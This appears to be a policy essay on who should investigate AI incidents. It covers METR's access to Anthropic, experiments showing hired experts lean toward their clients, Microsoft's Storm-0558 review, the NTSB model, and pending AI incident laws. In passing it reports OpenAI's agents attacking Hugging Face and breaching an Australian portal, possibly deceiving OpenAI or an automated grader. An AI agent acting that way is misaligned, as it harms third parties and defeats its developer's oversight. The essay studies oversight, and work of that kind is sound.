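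A much deeper study in November examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff into the company for eleven weeks, where they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

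Readers have to take much of that estimate on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk freely and say which findings depended on hidden evidence. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

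The far better informed November study lost most of its best evidence to redaction, while the lightly researched October review had no redactions. The more secrets evaluators see, the more a company will want to remove from their report, so the amount of redaction is a poor measure of how open the company has been. METR's right to describe the gaps is more useful to readers.

Deep access also let METR compare what Anthropic said in private and in public. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic said in its public August risk report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review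 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The wording of Anthropic's risk report is a more troubling sign about its candour than the mistaken July diagnosis. Anthropic corrected the diagnosis when its evidence changed, but in the risk report it published a more confident statement than its internal version, and readers of the public version could not have noticed the difference.

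Anthropic promised better terms in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Сизов's Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), describes a team of six with company laptops and office space. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's assessments of its risks, incidents and practices. It can still demand redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, but METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

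The November study ran under a broader right to redact anything non-public, perhaps because it had started in August under an older agreement. The new categories include customer data, details of how the models are built, and material covered by attorney-client privilege. After a serious incident, privilege could cover more than the other categories if the company's lawyers direct the technical analysis.

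Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers "No." Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that its people have close social ties to AI companies, sharing a research centre with some of their employees. An accountant with such ties, Gyges argues, would have to step aside. METR had already disclosed the ties. Its published criticisms suggest the ties have not silenced it, though readers cannot know what it might have softened. Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic granted METR's access and can withdraw it.

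The investigation of the Claude incidents was part of a separate agreement, which Anthropic announced on 9 September. It runs for an initial eight weeks, which the two sides can extend. METR can examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and speak to employees, who have permission to share confidential information. These terms are much more generous than the six days and fixed dates that METR's investigators had at OpenAI. Anthropic also said it intended to give METR as much time as it needed.

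Eight weeks from the announcement was 4 November. On 5 December, METR's front page featured its OpenAI investigation and the November study but no report on the Claude incidents, and METR does not appear to have published one elsewhere. It may have taken the extension. Its agreement covers all four incidents, including the January one, which Anthropic had so far studied in less depth than the others when it published its September assessment.

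## Experiments on whether experts favour whoever hires them

The cases so far don't show what the same investigators would have concluded if somebody else had hired them. When Quinn Emanuel wrote that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, it may have been favouring Cruise or reading unclear evidence fairly. An experiment can separate these explanations by randomly assigning experts to different clients or terms. Researchers have done this with pollution auditors in India and forensic psychologists in the United States, but nobody appears to have done it with law firms.

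### Pollution auditors chosen by the polluters

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the plant and the state regulator. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke an auditor's certificate for a false report.

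Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but taking and analysing the required samples at a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors presumably did not take all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat to the new system for two years, and the other 240 kept the usual one. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers linked pay to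 accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Near the end, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the usual system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors had placed 73% of the plants just below the limit, in the top quarter of the permitted range, but the colleges found only 19% there.

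Across all pollutants, auditors under the usual system reported readings as compliant 28.8 percentage points more often than the colleges did. The new system cut this excess by 23.4 points, leaving:

28.8 − 23.4 = 5.4 percentage points

False reports of compliance therefore fell by about 80%.

The audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new system, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest auditors. A comparison of the same firms' reports with the colleges' readings also suggested an improvement, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance.

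About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system, mostly because of cleaner waste water. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so plants slightly over the limit had little reason to respond to more honest reports.

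### Four changes at once

*Outsider Oversight* (2022), a paper on AI audits, cites the experiment as showing that audits were more accurate when the audited firm did not pay for them. But the researchers made three other changes at the same time, and their sample was too small to test each change separately.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depended on one another. If plants chose their auditors, even an auditor paid from a central pool would have a reason to please them. Repeat measurements would do little if plants could reward lenient auditors by rehiring them. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

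The accuracy bonus started a year after the other changes, which helps separate its effect from theirs. Auditors under the new system reported more pollution from the beginning, so the other changes had some effect without the bonus. The pollution they reported fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus began, so the bonus probably made their reports even more honest. This evidence is weaker than the main result, because the researchers did not assign the bonus at random and something else could have changed at the same time.

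An appointment pool for AI incidents could copy the random assignment and central payment, but repeat measurements would be harder. Although a second team can measure a plant's waste water again or reread an AI agent's transcripts, it can't repeat a witness's first interview, because by then the witness knows the questions and may have settled on a story.

### Psychologists who thought they had a side

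Many of the auditors in Gujarat must have known that their figures were false. Honest experts may also lean towards their clients, which would be more worrying for commissioned investigations. In American court cases, opposing experts who assessed the same sex offenders with the same instruments tended to give scores that helped their own side. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, offer two possible explanations. Lawyers may choose experts who already agree with them, or experts may change their opinions after being hired.

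Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, designed an experiment to tell these apart. They offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in return for paid work on case files. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, 118 people took the training and 108 returned three weeks later. Each met a lawyer for about 15 minutes. He told a randomly chosen half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the rest that he worked for the defence. All the experts then scored the same three offenders, and some scored a fourth. Only four guessed that the job was not real.

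The experts scored offenders on two well-known instruments, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) and the Static-99R. The PCL-R measures psychopathic traits, and a score of 30 or more is usually taken to indicate danger. Experts who thought they worked for the prosecution scored the three main offenders about three points higher on average than those who thought they worked for the defence. The researchers also compared each prosecution expert with each defence expert. In 29% of these pairings, the prosecution expert's score was more than six points higher, a gap that normal variation should produce less than 3% of the time. The bias was smaller on the Static-99R, a more standardised tool for estimating whether a sex offender will offend again.

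The largest difference between the two groups was 0.85 standard deviations, according to Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* If both groups' scores followed bell curves of equal width, the chance that a random prosecution expert scored an offender higher than a random defence expert would be:

Φ(0.85 / √2) ≈ 73%

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Without bias the chance would be 50%. Even the largest effect left many pairs of experts in the opposite order to the one bias would predict, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* notes that not every expert showed bias.

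Both groups received the same pay, so the size of the fee cannot explain the difference. A short briefing and the experts' belief that they were working for one side were enough to produce it. But the experiment had no neutral group, so it cannot show whether the prosecution's experts scored too high, the defence's too low, or both.

### Mixed results in later studies

Later research only partly supports the finding. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) cites Canadian field studies with similar results for the PCL-R. Experiments on how experts judge a witness's credibility have been less consistent. Sauerland and colleagues produced a bias by giving participants letters from the prosecution or the defence, but Arbiyah and colleagues could not produce one with the same materials.

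Otzipka and Volbert ran an experiment in Germany with 159 psychologists and psychology students. Each participant acted for the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court, and read an ambiguous case of alleged child abuse. Their ratings of the accusation's credibility did not differ significantly by side. But when they listed the evidence that had influenced them most, those working for the defence chose more evidence against the accusation than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer.

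Half of the participants used a structured method from intelligence work, in which an analyst compares every piece of evidence with every competing explanation. The method did not significantly reduce the bias, so an investigator's assurance that she considered the alternatives is weak protection against it. The study had fewer participants than the 206 originally planned and could have missed a modest effect on the ratings. Each side's letter also stressed the evidence that helped it, so participants may have been responding to what they read first rather than to who had hired them.

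Experts seem to show more bias when they have more room for judgement. The bias was stronger on the less standardised PCL-R, and Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* describes research that suggests the same. If this holds for company investigations, their timelines should be more reliable than their conclusions about what people intended. Two cases are too few to confirm this, but the investigations of GM and Cruise fit the prediction. In both, the later settlement with prosecutors cast more doubt on the finding about intent than on the other findings.

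In real investigations, experts and clients also choose each other, which Murrie's team prevented by assigning sides at random. Neal surveyed 206 forensic psychologists who practised where the death penalty was in force. Eighteen would take capital cases from the defence but not the prosecution, and on average they opposed the death penalty more strongly than those who would work for anyone. None would work for the prosecution but not the defence. An AI company can similarly choose evaluators who already share its view of a risk, without having to influence them.

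### From psychologists to law firms and AI evaluators

Murrie told Childress (2013), in *Can Juries Rely on Forensic Experts?*, that the pull towards one's own side is "probably universal" in professions whose members work for a side. His team tested only forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, so his claim about other professions is an opinion.

Law firms work under different conditions. The psychologists scored files after one short meeting, whereas a law firm may spend months with its client, reviewing more evidence but also growing more attached to the client. Prosecutors may later check the firm's conclusions. The psychologists also knew which answer would help their side, while a board committee's wishes can be less obvious, and it may even want evidence against the chief executive.

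Rebecca Files and Michelle Liu studied company investigations directly, but without an experiment. They examined 526 companies that had to correct their published accounts between 1997 and 2017, and summarised the results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Importance of Independent Internal Investigations* (2022). Independent directors led 52% of the investigations, and managers, in-house lawyers or other insiders led the rest. When independent directors led, the chief executive was almost 50% more likely to leave and the SEC was 36% less likely to punish the company. Hiring an outside law or accounting firm was not associated with SEC punishment.

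These figures suggest that the SEC cares more about who oversees an investigation than about whether outsiders help with it. They do not show that independent leaders reached more accurate conclusions. Companies chose them more often when the misconduct was severe, which could by itself explain why more chief executives left. Powerful chief executives were more likely to face an investigation led by insiders, and they may also have been harder to remove. Files and Liu conclude that independent directors protect the company at the expense of its executives, so even a severe report may serve the client.

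Some AI evaluators, like METR at OpenAI, take no fee but need the company's goodwill for future access. Neither experiment tested whether that need biases people the way a client's money or loyalty to a side can. Researchers could test this by giving evaluators identical transcripts and randomly telling each one that either the developer or a regulator had commissioned the review.

### Does reputation keep investigators honest?

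Defenders of paid investigators reply that a firm caught favouring its clients would lose its reputation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes outside audits of AI developers, makes this argument, saying that auditors' reputations "rest almost entirely on the quality and integrity of their assessments". It also recommends disclosing financial ties and restricting moves between auditors and the companies they audit.

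Reputation works only if the investigator is likely to be found out. Suppose that a harsh report would cost a law firm $2 million in future work, and that exposure as a whitewasher would cost it $50 million. A purely selfish firm would gain by favouring its client whenever the chance of exposure was below:

2 / 50 = 4%

Publishing a report with its evidence raises that chance, while delivering the findings orally lowers it.

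An investigating firm can also profit from a reputation for leniency, because the company under investigation hires it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested which reputation paid better for pollution auditors in Gujarat in *What Does Reputation Buy?* They could measure the accuracy of 17 audit firms working for plants under the usual system. Fifteen appeared to under-report pollution, seven of them by a statistically significant amount, and the other two showed no clear bias.

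Yet more accurate auditors seemed to earn more. Auditors at the 75th percentile of accuracy received fees about 12% higher than those at the 25th, though with so few auditors this could be chance. The plants they audited also received 22% fewer costly penalties. Duflo and colleagues suggest that cleaner plants hired accurate auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide, while dirtier plants bought lenient reports.

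Reputation therefore supported some honest auditors but did not make auditors in general honest. Even this support may have depended on the regulator, whose head said it knew which auditors were good. People who read a law firm's investigation report rarely know which firms are good.

Larger firms with more to lose can also favour whoever pays them. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia on two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

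Professional duties probably prevent some deliberate lying, but they are less effective against bias that experts do not notice. The psychologists in Murrie's experiment had an ethical duty to be impartial. When the researchers later asked who was most vulnerable to bias, older experts named younger ones and public employees named private practitioners. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* reports that forensic evaluators often recommend willpower and introspection to reduce bias, but neither helps people who think their colleagues are the biased ones.

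A law firm's duties may add to the bias, because lawyers owe loyalty to their clients. Professional rules forbid the firm from lying to a regulator for a client, but they do not require it to choose the less flattering reading when the evidence supports two.

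## Investigators the company does not choose

Anthropic withdrew its mistaken explanation within six weeks, while it expected METR to see the evidence. Microsoft left a mistaken explanation of a serious hack uncorrected for six months, and changed it only after a government review board had repeatedly asked when it would do so.

### The key in the crash dump

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into the Microsoft email accounts of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The victims included the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. They forged proof that they had logged in, using a stolen signing key, a secret code Microsoft uses to certify logins. The key dated from 2016 and should have worked only on consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open government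 and business accounts too.

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (6 September 2023) gave an account of how the hackers got the key. A signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a snapshot of its memory, called a crash dump, which included the key because of a software error. Staff then moved the dump to a less protected network for debugging, where hackers who had taken over an engineer's account could reach it. Microsoft acknowledged that it had no logs of the theft and called this route "the most probable mechanism". But it presented the earlier steps, including the key's presence in the dump, as findings, and wrote that its technical investigation had concluded.

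TechTarget's *How Storm-0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* treated the matter as settled, reporting that Microsoft had "confirmed" the key was stolen from its own network. The security company Wiz was more careful in its *Storm-0558 Update*, where researchers praised Microsoft for its openness but thought its post raised "as many questions as it answers".

The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel of officials and private-sector experts, found that Microsoft had no evidence the key had ever been in a crash dump. According to the board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), Microsoft told it in November 2023 that it had realised soon after publishing its statements that they were inaccurate, and that it was debating when to update them. On 5 March 2024 Microsoft wrote that it intended to do so "in the near future". It published the correction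 a week later, as the board was finishing its review.

Microsoft had drawn up 46 hypotheses about the theft and was still investigating them nine months after it discovered the intrusion. With so many possibilities, even the leading one may well be wrong. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that one hypothesis has a 20% chance of being true and the other 45 share the remaining 80%. Each of the others then averages:

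80% / 45 ≈ 1.8%

The leading hypothesis is about eleven times as likely as its average rival, yet it will be wrong four times out of five.

Microsoft's correction also understated the original error. It described the September post as stating that the hackers' access "may have resulted from a crash dump", but Microsoft had stated outright in that post that the key was in the dump and that it had fixed the flaw that let it in. Customers had reason to believe that Microsoft had found and fixed the problem. The board thought the hackers might have taken other keys as well, and Microsoft could not rule this out.

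The board could also question Microsoft's competitors, which a company's own investigators would find difficult. It interviewed 20 organisations, including other large cloud providers, and found that those providers had security controls that Microsoft lacked. Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer signing keys in 2021, after a replacement contributed to a major outage, and had no system to warn staff that a key was getting old. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture needed an overhaul. Cruise's investigators, by contrast, did not examine the company's safety culture.

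The board never found out how the hackers stole the key, but it established that Microsoft did not know either. It took much of its technical account from Microsoft's briefings, and many footnotes in its report cite only an anonymised source, so readers cannot check them.

### A board that could only ask

The board had no subpoena power. It wrote that Microsoft had cooperated fully, but Microsoft had a strong reason to, since the federal government was a victim of the hack and a major customer. An AI developer that sold little to the government could have refused.

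The board was also easy to abolish. The executive branch had set it up as an advisory body, and on 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to office, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members. SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board* quotes the department's stated reason, a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reports that the department dismissed the members of all its advisory boards, including one on AI safety and security.

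The Cyber Safety Review Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a series of attacks on American telephone companies, when Trump disbanded it, SecureWorld reported. Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* (2025) argues that Congress lost information it needs for oversight and legislation. Senators later asked the Department of Homeland Security to bring the board back, according to Barnabi's *Lawmakers urge DHS to reestablish Cyber Safety Review Board disbanded by Trump*. The board's future was still undecided in September 2025, when Greene's *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?* suggested ways to improve it.

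### How crash investigators work

Greene describes the review board as loosely modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aircraft accidents and selected crashes on roads, railways and water. The NTSB has a much firmer legal basis than the review board. Congress made it an independent agency in 1974. The Senate confirms its five members, who serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same political party. The NTSB can subpoena witnesses and records and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena.

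The NTSB has only a few hundred staff, so it borrows expertise through its party system. It invites organisations whose products, employees or operations were involved in the accident to join the investigation as parties. After a plane crash, these usually include the airline and the makers of the aircraft and engines. Each party sends technical staff, who examine the evidence in groups led by NTSB investigators.

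A party to the investigation cannot send anyone who holds a legal position or who represents claimants or their insurers. Witnesses may still bring a lawyer to an interview, and the company's lawyers can advise it from outside. But the machine's engineers explain it to the investigators, and a public official directs their work. Cruise and GM, by contrast, hired law firms, which questioned the engineers.

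The NTSB relies partly on good relations with the parties to an investigation. A speaker in Flight Test Safety's *Working With The NTSB* urges test organisations to ask about any step they don't understand, because there is almost always a reason for it. The NTSB can also expel a party. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, because the company had published information about the crash before investigators had checked it.

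The parties may propose findings, but they do not write the report. NTSB staff analyse the evidence, and the board members vote on the probable cause, usually at a public meeting in major cases. The NTSB can make recommendations, but it does not decide who is legally to blame, and it cannot fine anyone or order a recall.

Federal law also bars the use of the board's accident reports in lawsuits for damages. The rule is meant to give companies less reason to treat the investigation as preparation for a trial. It covers the board's conclusions about the cause, but plaintiffs can generally use the factual reports that individual investigators write.

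The NTSB also publishes much of its evidence in a public docket, which can include interview transcripts, test results and data from the vehicle. It withholds some material, such as cockpit recorder audio, but the company does not decide what to withhold. Anyone who doubts the NTSB's finding of probable cause can therefore check it against the docket. Outsiders had no such record for checking WilmerHale's conclusions about Altman.

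Legal powers cannot recover evidence that no longer exists. After a panel blew off a Boeing 737 in January 2024, the NTSB's chair told senators that Boeing could find no record of who had removed the panel at its factory, and that newer security footage had overwritten the old. Microsoft dated the start of the 2023 intrusion to 15 May, but it normally kept the relevant logs for only 30 days, and the review board heard that the hackers might have got in earlier. Someone investigating an AI lab would need a law that made developers keep transcripts and copies of their models as well as hand them over.

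### Uber's test car in Tempe

The NTSB has already investigated a death involving an AI system. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver behind the wheel was looking at her phone.

Uber was a party to the investigation. The car's data showed that its sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and each time the classification changed, it discarded the record of her movements that it needed to predict her path. It had no provision for pedestrians who crossed outside a crosswalk. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but then waited another second, because Uber had added a delay to prevent unnecessary braking. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking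 to switch off in automated mode.

The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. But it also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and driver supervision, which it traced to an inadequate safety culture. It faulted Arizona, too, for weak oversight of automated cars, which a law firm working for Uber would have had little reason to examine. The docket revealed 37 earlier crashes involving Uber's automated test cars, although in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber.

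In March 2019, a prosecutor announced that there was no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The NTSB criticised the company eight months later, because it was investigating what caused the crash rather than whether Uber was criminally liable. If the prosecutor's decision had been the only public result, Uber could have presented it as a clearance.

### What AI incident laws require

No authority yet has a comparable role for AI. The main laws instead require developers to report incidents.

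| Rule | Deadline for the first report | Recipient | Who examines the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in urgent cases | No body has this specific task |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | No body has this specific task |
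| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | National authorities | The provider, which must cooperate with the authorities |
| EU code of practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office | The developer, though the AI Office can demand evidence |

California requires a developer to report only the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The developer does not have to explain the cause. The state keeps the reports confidential and will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

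The definition of a reportable incident is also narrow. Of the four kinds Sidhu and colleagues list, three require harm: death or injury from theft of or tampering with a model's weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth, described earlier, is deception of the developer. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents injured nobody, so it would probably have to qualify as deception to be reportable. Lawyers could argue about whether the agents were deceiving OpenAI or only an automated grader, and whether their conduct showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Because the reports are confidential, the public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

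The final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act replaced an earlier definition of an incident with California's. New York's new office will also publish assessments of large developers. Its role is therefore broader than that of California's emergency office, but does not include finding out why a particular incident happened. In both states, the attorney general can sue a developer that fails to report and can seek evidence for the case. Such a lawsuit would establish whether the developer broke the law, but might not identify the technical cause of the incident.

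European law goes further. Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as one used in hiring or medical care, to investigate serious incidents. The provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This protects evidence that an honest repair might otherwise destroy. But the EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, and the Act's definition of a serious incident excludes events that could have caused harm but did not.

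Under separate rules, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the code of practice that sets out how to comply. It calls for an analysis of the root cause and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The company still does that analysis itself.

But the AI Office can check it. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, appoint independent experts, and obtain access to a model, including its source code, to assess compliance or investigate serious risks. It can fine a developer that refuses. Of the authorities covered by these four rules, the AI Office comes closest to a public investigator of AI incidents. However, the provisions on general-purpose models cover documents, information and access to the model, not compulsory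 staff interviews, and they do not require the Commission to publish an account of the cause.

Reporting laws also depend on the company noticing the incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Johnson (2026) recounts in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* that OpenAI's agents breached a statistics portal used by Australia's social services agency in June 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August. According to Australia's prime minister, the company told his government only on 10 September, in a message to a general email inbox.

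### Arnold and Llerena's proposal

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, want Congress to create something closer to the NTSB. In a September 2026 article for *The Guardian*, which Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes at length, they argue that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts of the Hugging Face incident and OpenAI's conduct.

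They wrote that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent. This is slightly too strong, because Hugging Face had investigated the attack using its own logs. But nobody could examine OpenAI's side without the company's permission.

The proposed investigator could compel documents and testimony, examine the AI systems involved, and bring in outside experts such as METR. In return, developers would get several protections. An investigation would open only after a clearly defined trigger and would be limited to the incident. The law would protect certain confidential information. One agency would have priority, so that a company would not face several investigations of the same event.

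The trigger and the limit on scope would need careful drafting. If the trigger required serious physical harm, as most of California's definition does, the investigator could not have opened a case on Hugging Face. If "the incident" meant only the attack itself, the investigator would face some of the same restrictions as METR and Redwood. The NTSB is a useful example because it also investigates causes that lie outside the accident itself. In Tempe, these included decisions Uber had made months before the crash, such as replacing two safety drivers per car with one.

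### The bills in Congress

Johnson describes a bill from Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, that comes closest to this proposal. It would create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations with subpoena power and its own engineers and forensic experts. Like the NTSB, the board would have five members serving five-year terms, with no more than three from one party, and it would not assign legal fault. It could also investigate near misses.

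Markey's board would review attacks by AI agents that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether Hugging Face would count as either. Incidents that involve no hacking, such as a model giving users dangerous advice, would fall outside that part of the board's work.

Members of both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board in November 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026). A bill that Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced on 21 July would put an AI Risk Board inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, with members chosen by officials (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). AIP's *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026) lists no co-sponsors for Warner's bill. A board whose members are chosen by serving officials would be much less independent than the NTSB.

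Other bills focus on reporting. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from the office of Rep. Nathaniel Moran, describes a Republican proposal to make developers report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the secretary of commerce. Moran and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, also proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require both reporting and the ability to shut models down. Companies that broke the rules could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Lieu's office.

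The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would require audits and transparency reports (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). Audits could find weaknesses before an incident. But if the developer picks the auditor, the audits would have the same flaw that Duflo and colleagues measured in Gujarat.

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached a vote of the full House by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats won both chambers in November (Starks 2026, *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity*), but the old Congress sits until 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

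The prospects after that are uncertain. Seven of the 26 founding members of a new House caucus on AI safety are Republicans. But *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) notes the White House's "steadfast opposition" to regulating AI, and the president can veto a bill.

Congress can investigate on its own in the meantime. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach* (2026) reports on requests for information about the Hugging Face attack. One came from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, who called OpenAI leaders' decisions "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). Committees can issue subpoenas and question executives in public, as senators did with GM. But they are poorly equipped to read 1,300 transcripts, and a senator who has already called a company's decisions reckless is not a neutral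 investigator.

States could also investigate. Fox-Sowell's *Should states treat AI incidents like aviation accidents, and investigate?* describes a framework from the Aspen Institute, a policy organisation, for states to follow when AI produces dangerous results. A state could act without Congress, but if all fifty did, their investigators would compete for the same few experts.

### Expertise, secrets and delay

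The shortage of experts is a serious practical objection. *Dems seek top-to-bottom assessment of CISA workforce* (Starks, 2026) reported that about 1,000 people have left CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency. AI companies can also pay experts far more than a government can. A new board would have to pay for computing power too, for which OpenAI gave METR and Redwood free credits.

The party system offers a partial answer, since the developer's engineers could explain their systems under a public investigator's direction. But the parties have an interest in the result, while the victims and their lawyers cannot take part. The NTSB's own specialists know enough about cars and aircraft to notice when a manufacturer's explanation is wrong, but few people outside the leading AI companies could do the same for a training run.

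A public board could hire METR or similar groups to fill that gap, and its subpoenas would make those groups less dependent on the companies' goodwill. The UK AI Security Institute already has enough technical staff to replay an AI model's misconduct outside the company that built it, so governments can recruit such people if they are willing to pay for them.

Trade secrets are a weaker objection to an investigation than to publishing its findings. The NTSB already sees confidential designs, and federal law restricts when it can release them. It may release them to protect public health and safety, but only after it notifies the company and lets it comment. A similar rule for AI would let the company argue for redactions but leave the decision to the investigator. An AI investigation board would need strong security, because if it held several developers' model weights and attack transcripts,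 it would attract the same hackers who stole Microsoft's key.

Thorough investigations are also slow. The NTSB took 20 months to finish its Uber report. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the agency's final report on Waymo robotaxis that had driven past school buses collecting children to take 12 to 24 months. The Cyber Safety Review Board took about seven months to complete its Microsoft review, whereas METR and Redwood published four weeks after agreeing terms with OpenAI. An AI developer may replace a model several times in 20 months, so a report that takes that long could describe a system no longer in use.

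Koopman expected the NTSB to publish preliminary facts on Waymo within 30 days. This suggests that an AI investigator could publish a timeline and any urgent warnings within weeks, and wait to name causes until it had tested them. Anthropic and Microsoft both erred by announcing a cause too early.

Delay also hurts victims. Signature Resolution (2025), a mediation firm, points out that people suing over an air crash cannot get the wreckage, maintenance records or recorder data until the NTSB has finished. Such delays are less necessary with digital evidence, because an investigator can copy a transcript and leave the original for a court.

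### Political control and candour

What happened to the Cyber Safety Review Board shows that an advisory body has little protection from the government it serves. Establishing the body by statute would help, since a president cannot simply abolish an agency that Congress has created. But fixed terms and party limits do not guarantee that its members will be protected. The law allows a president to remove an NTSB member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, and Brown sued.

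An investigator of AI companies would face stronger political pressure than one that studies plane crashes. The government buys AI systems for its own use, regards them as vital to competition with China, and may have political friends or enemies among the companies' owners. It might protect one developer and pursue another. Public dockets are the best defence, because outsiders could compare the conclusions with the evidence. But a board under political control could decline to open a case, and then there would be no docket.

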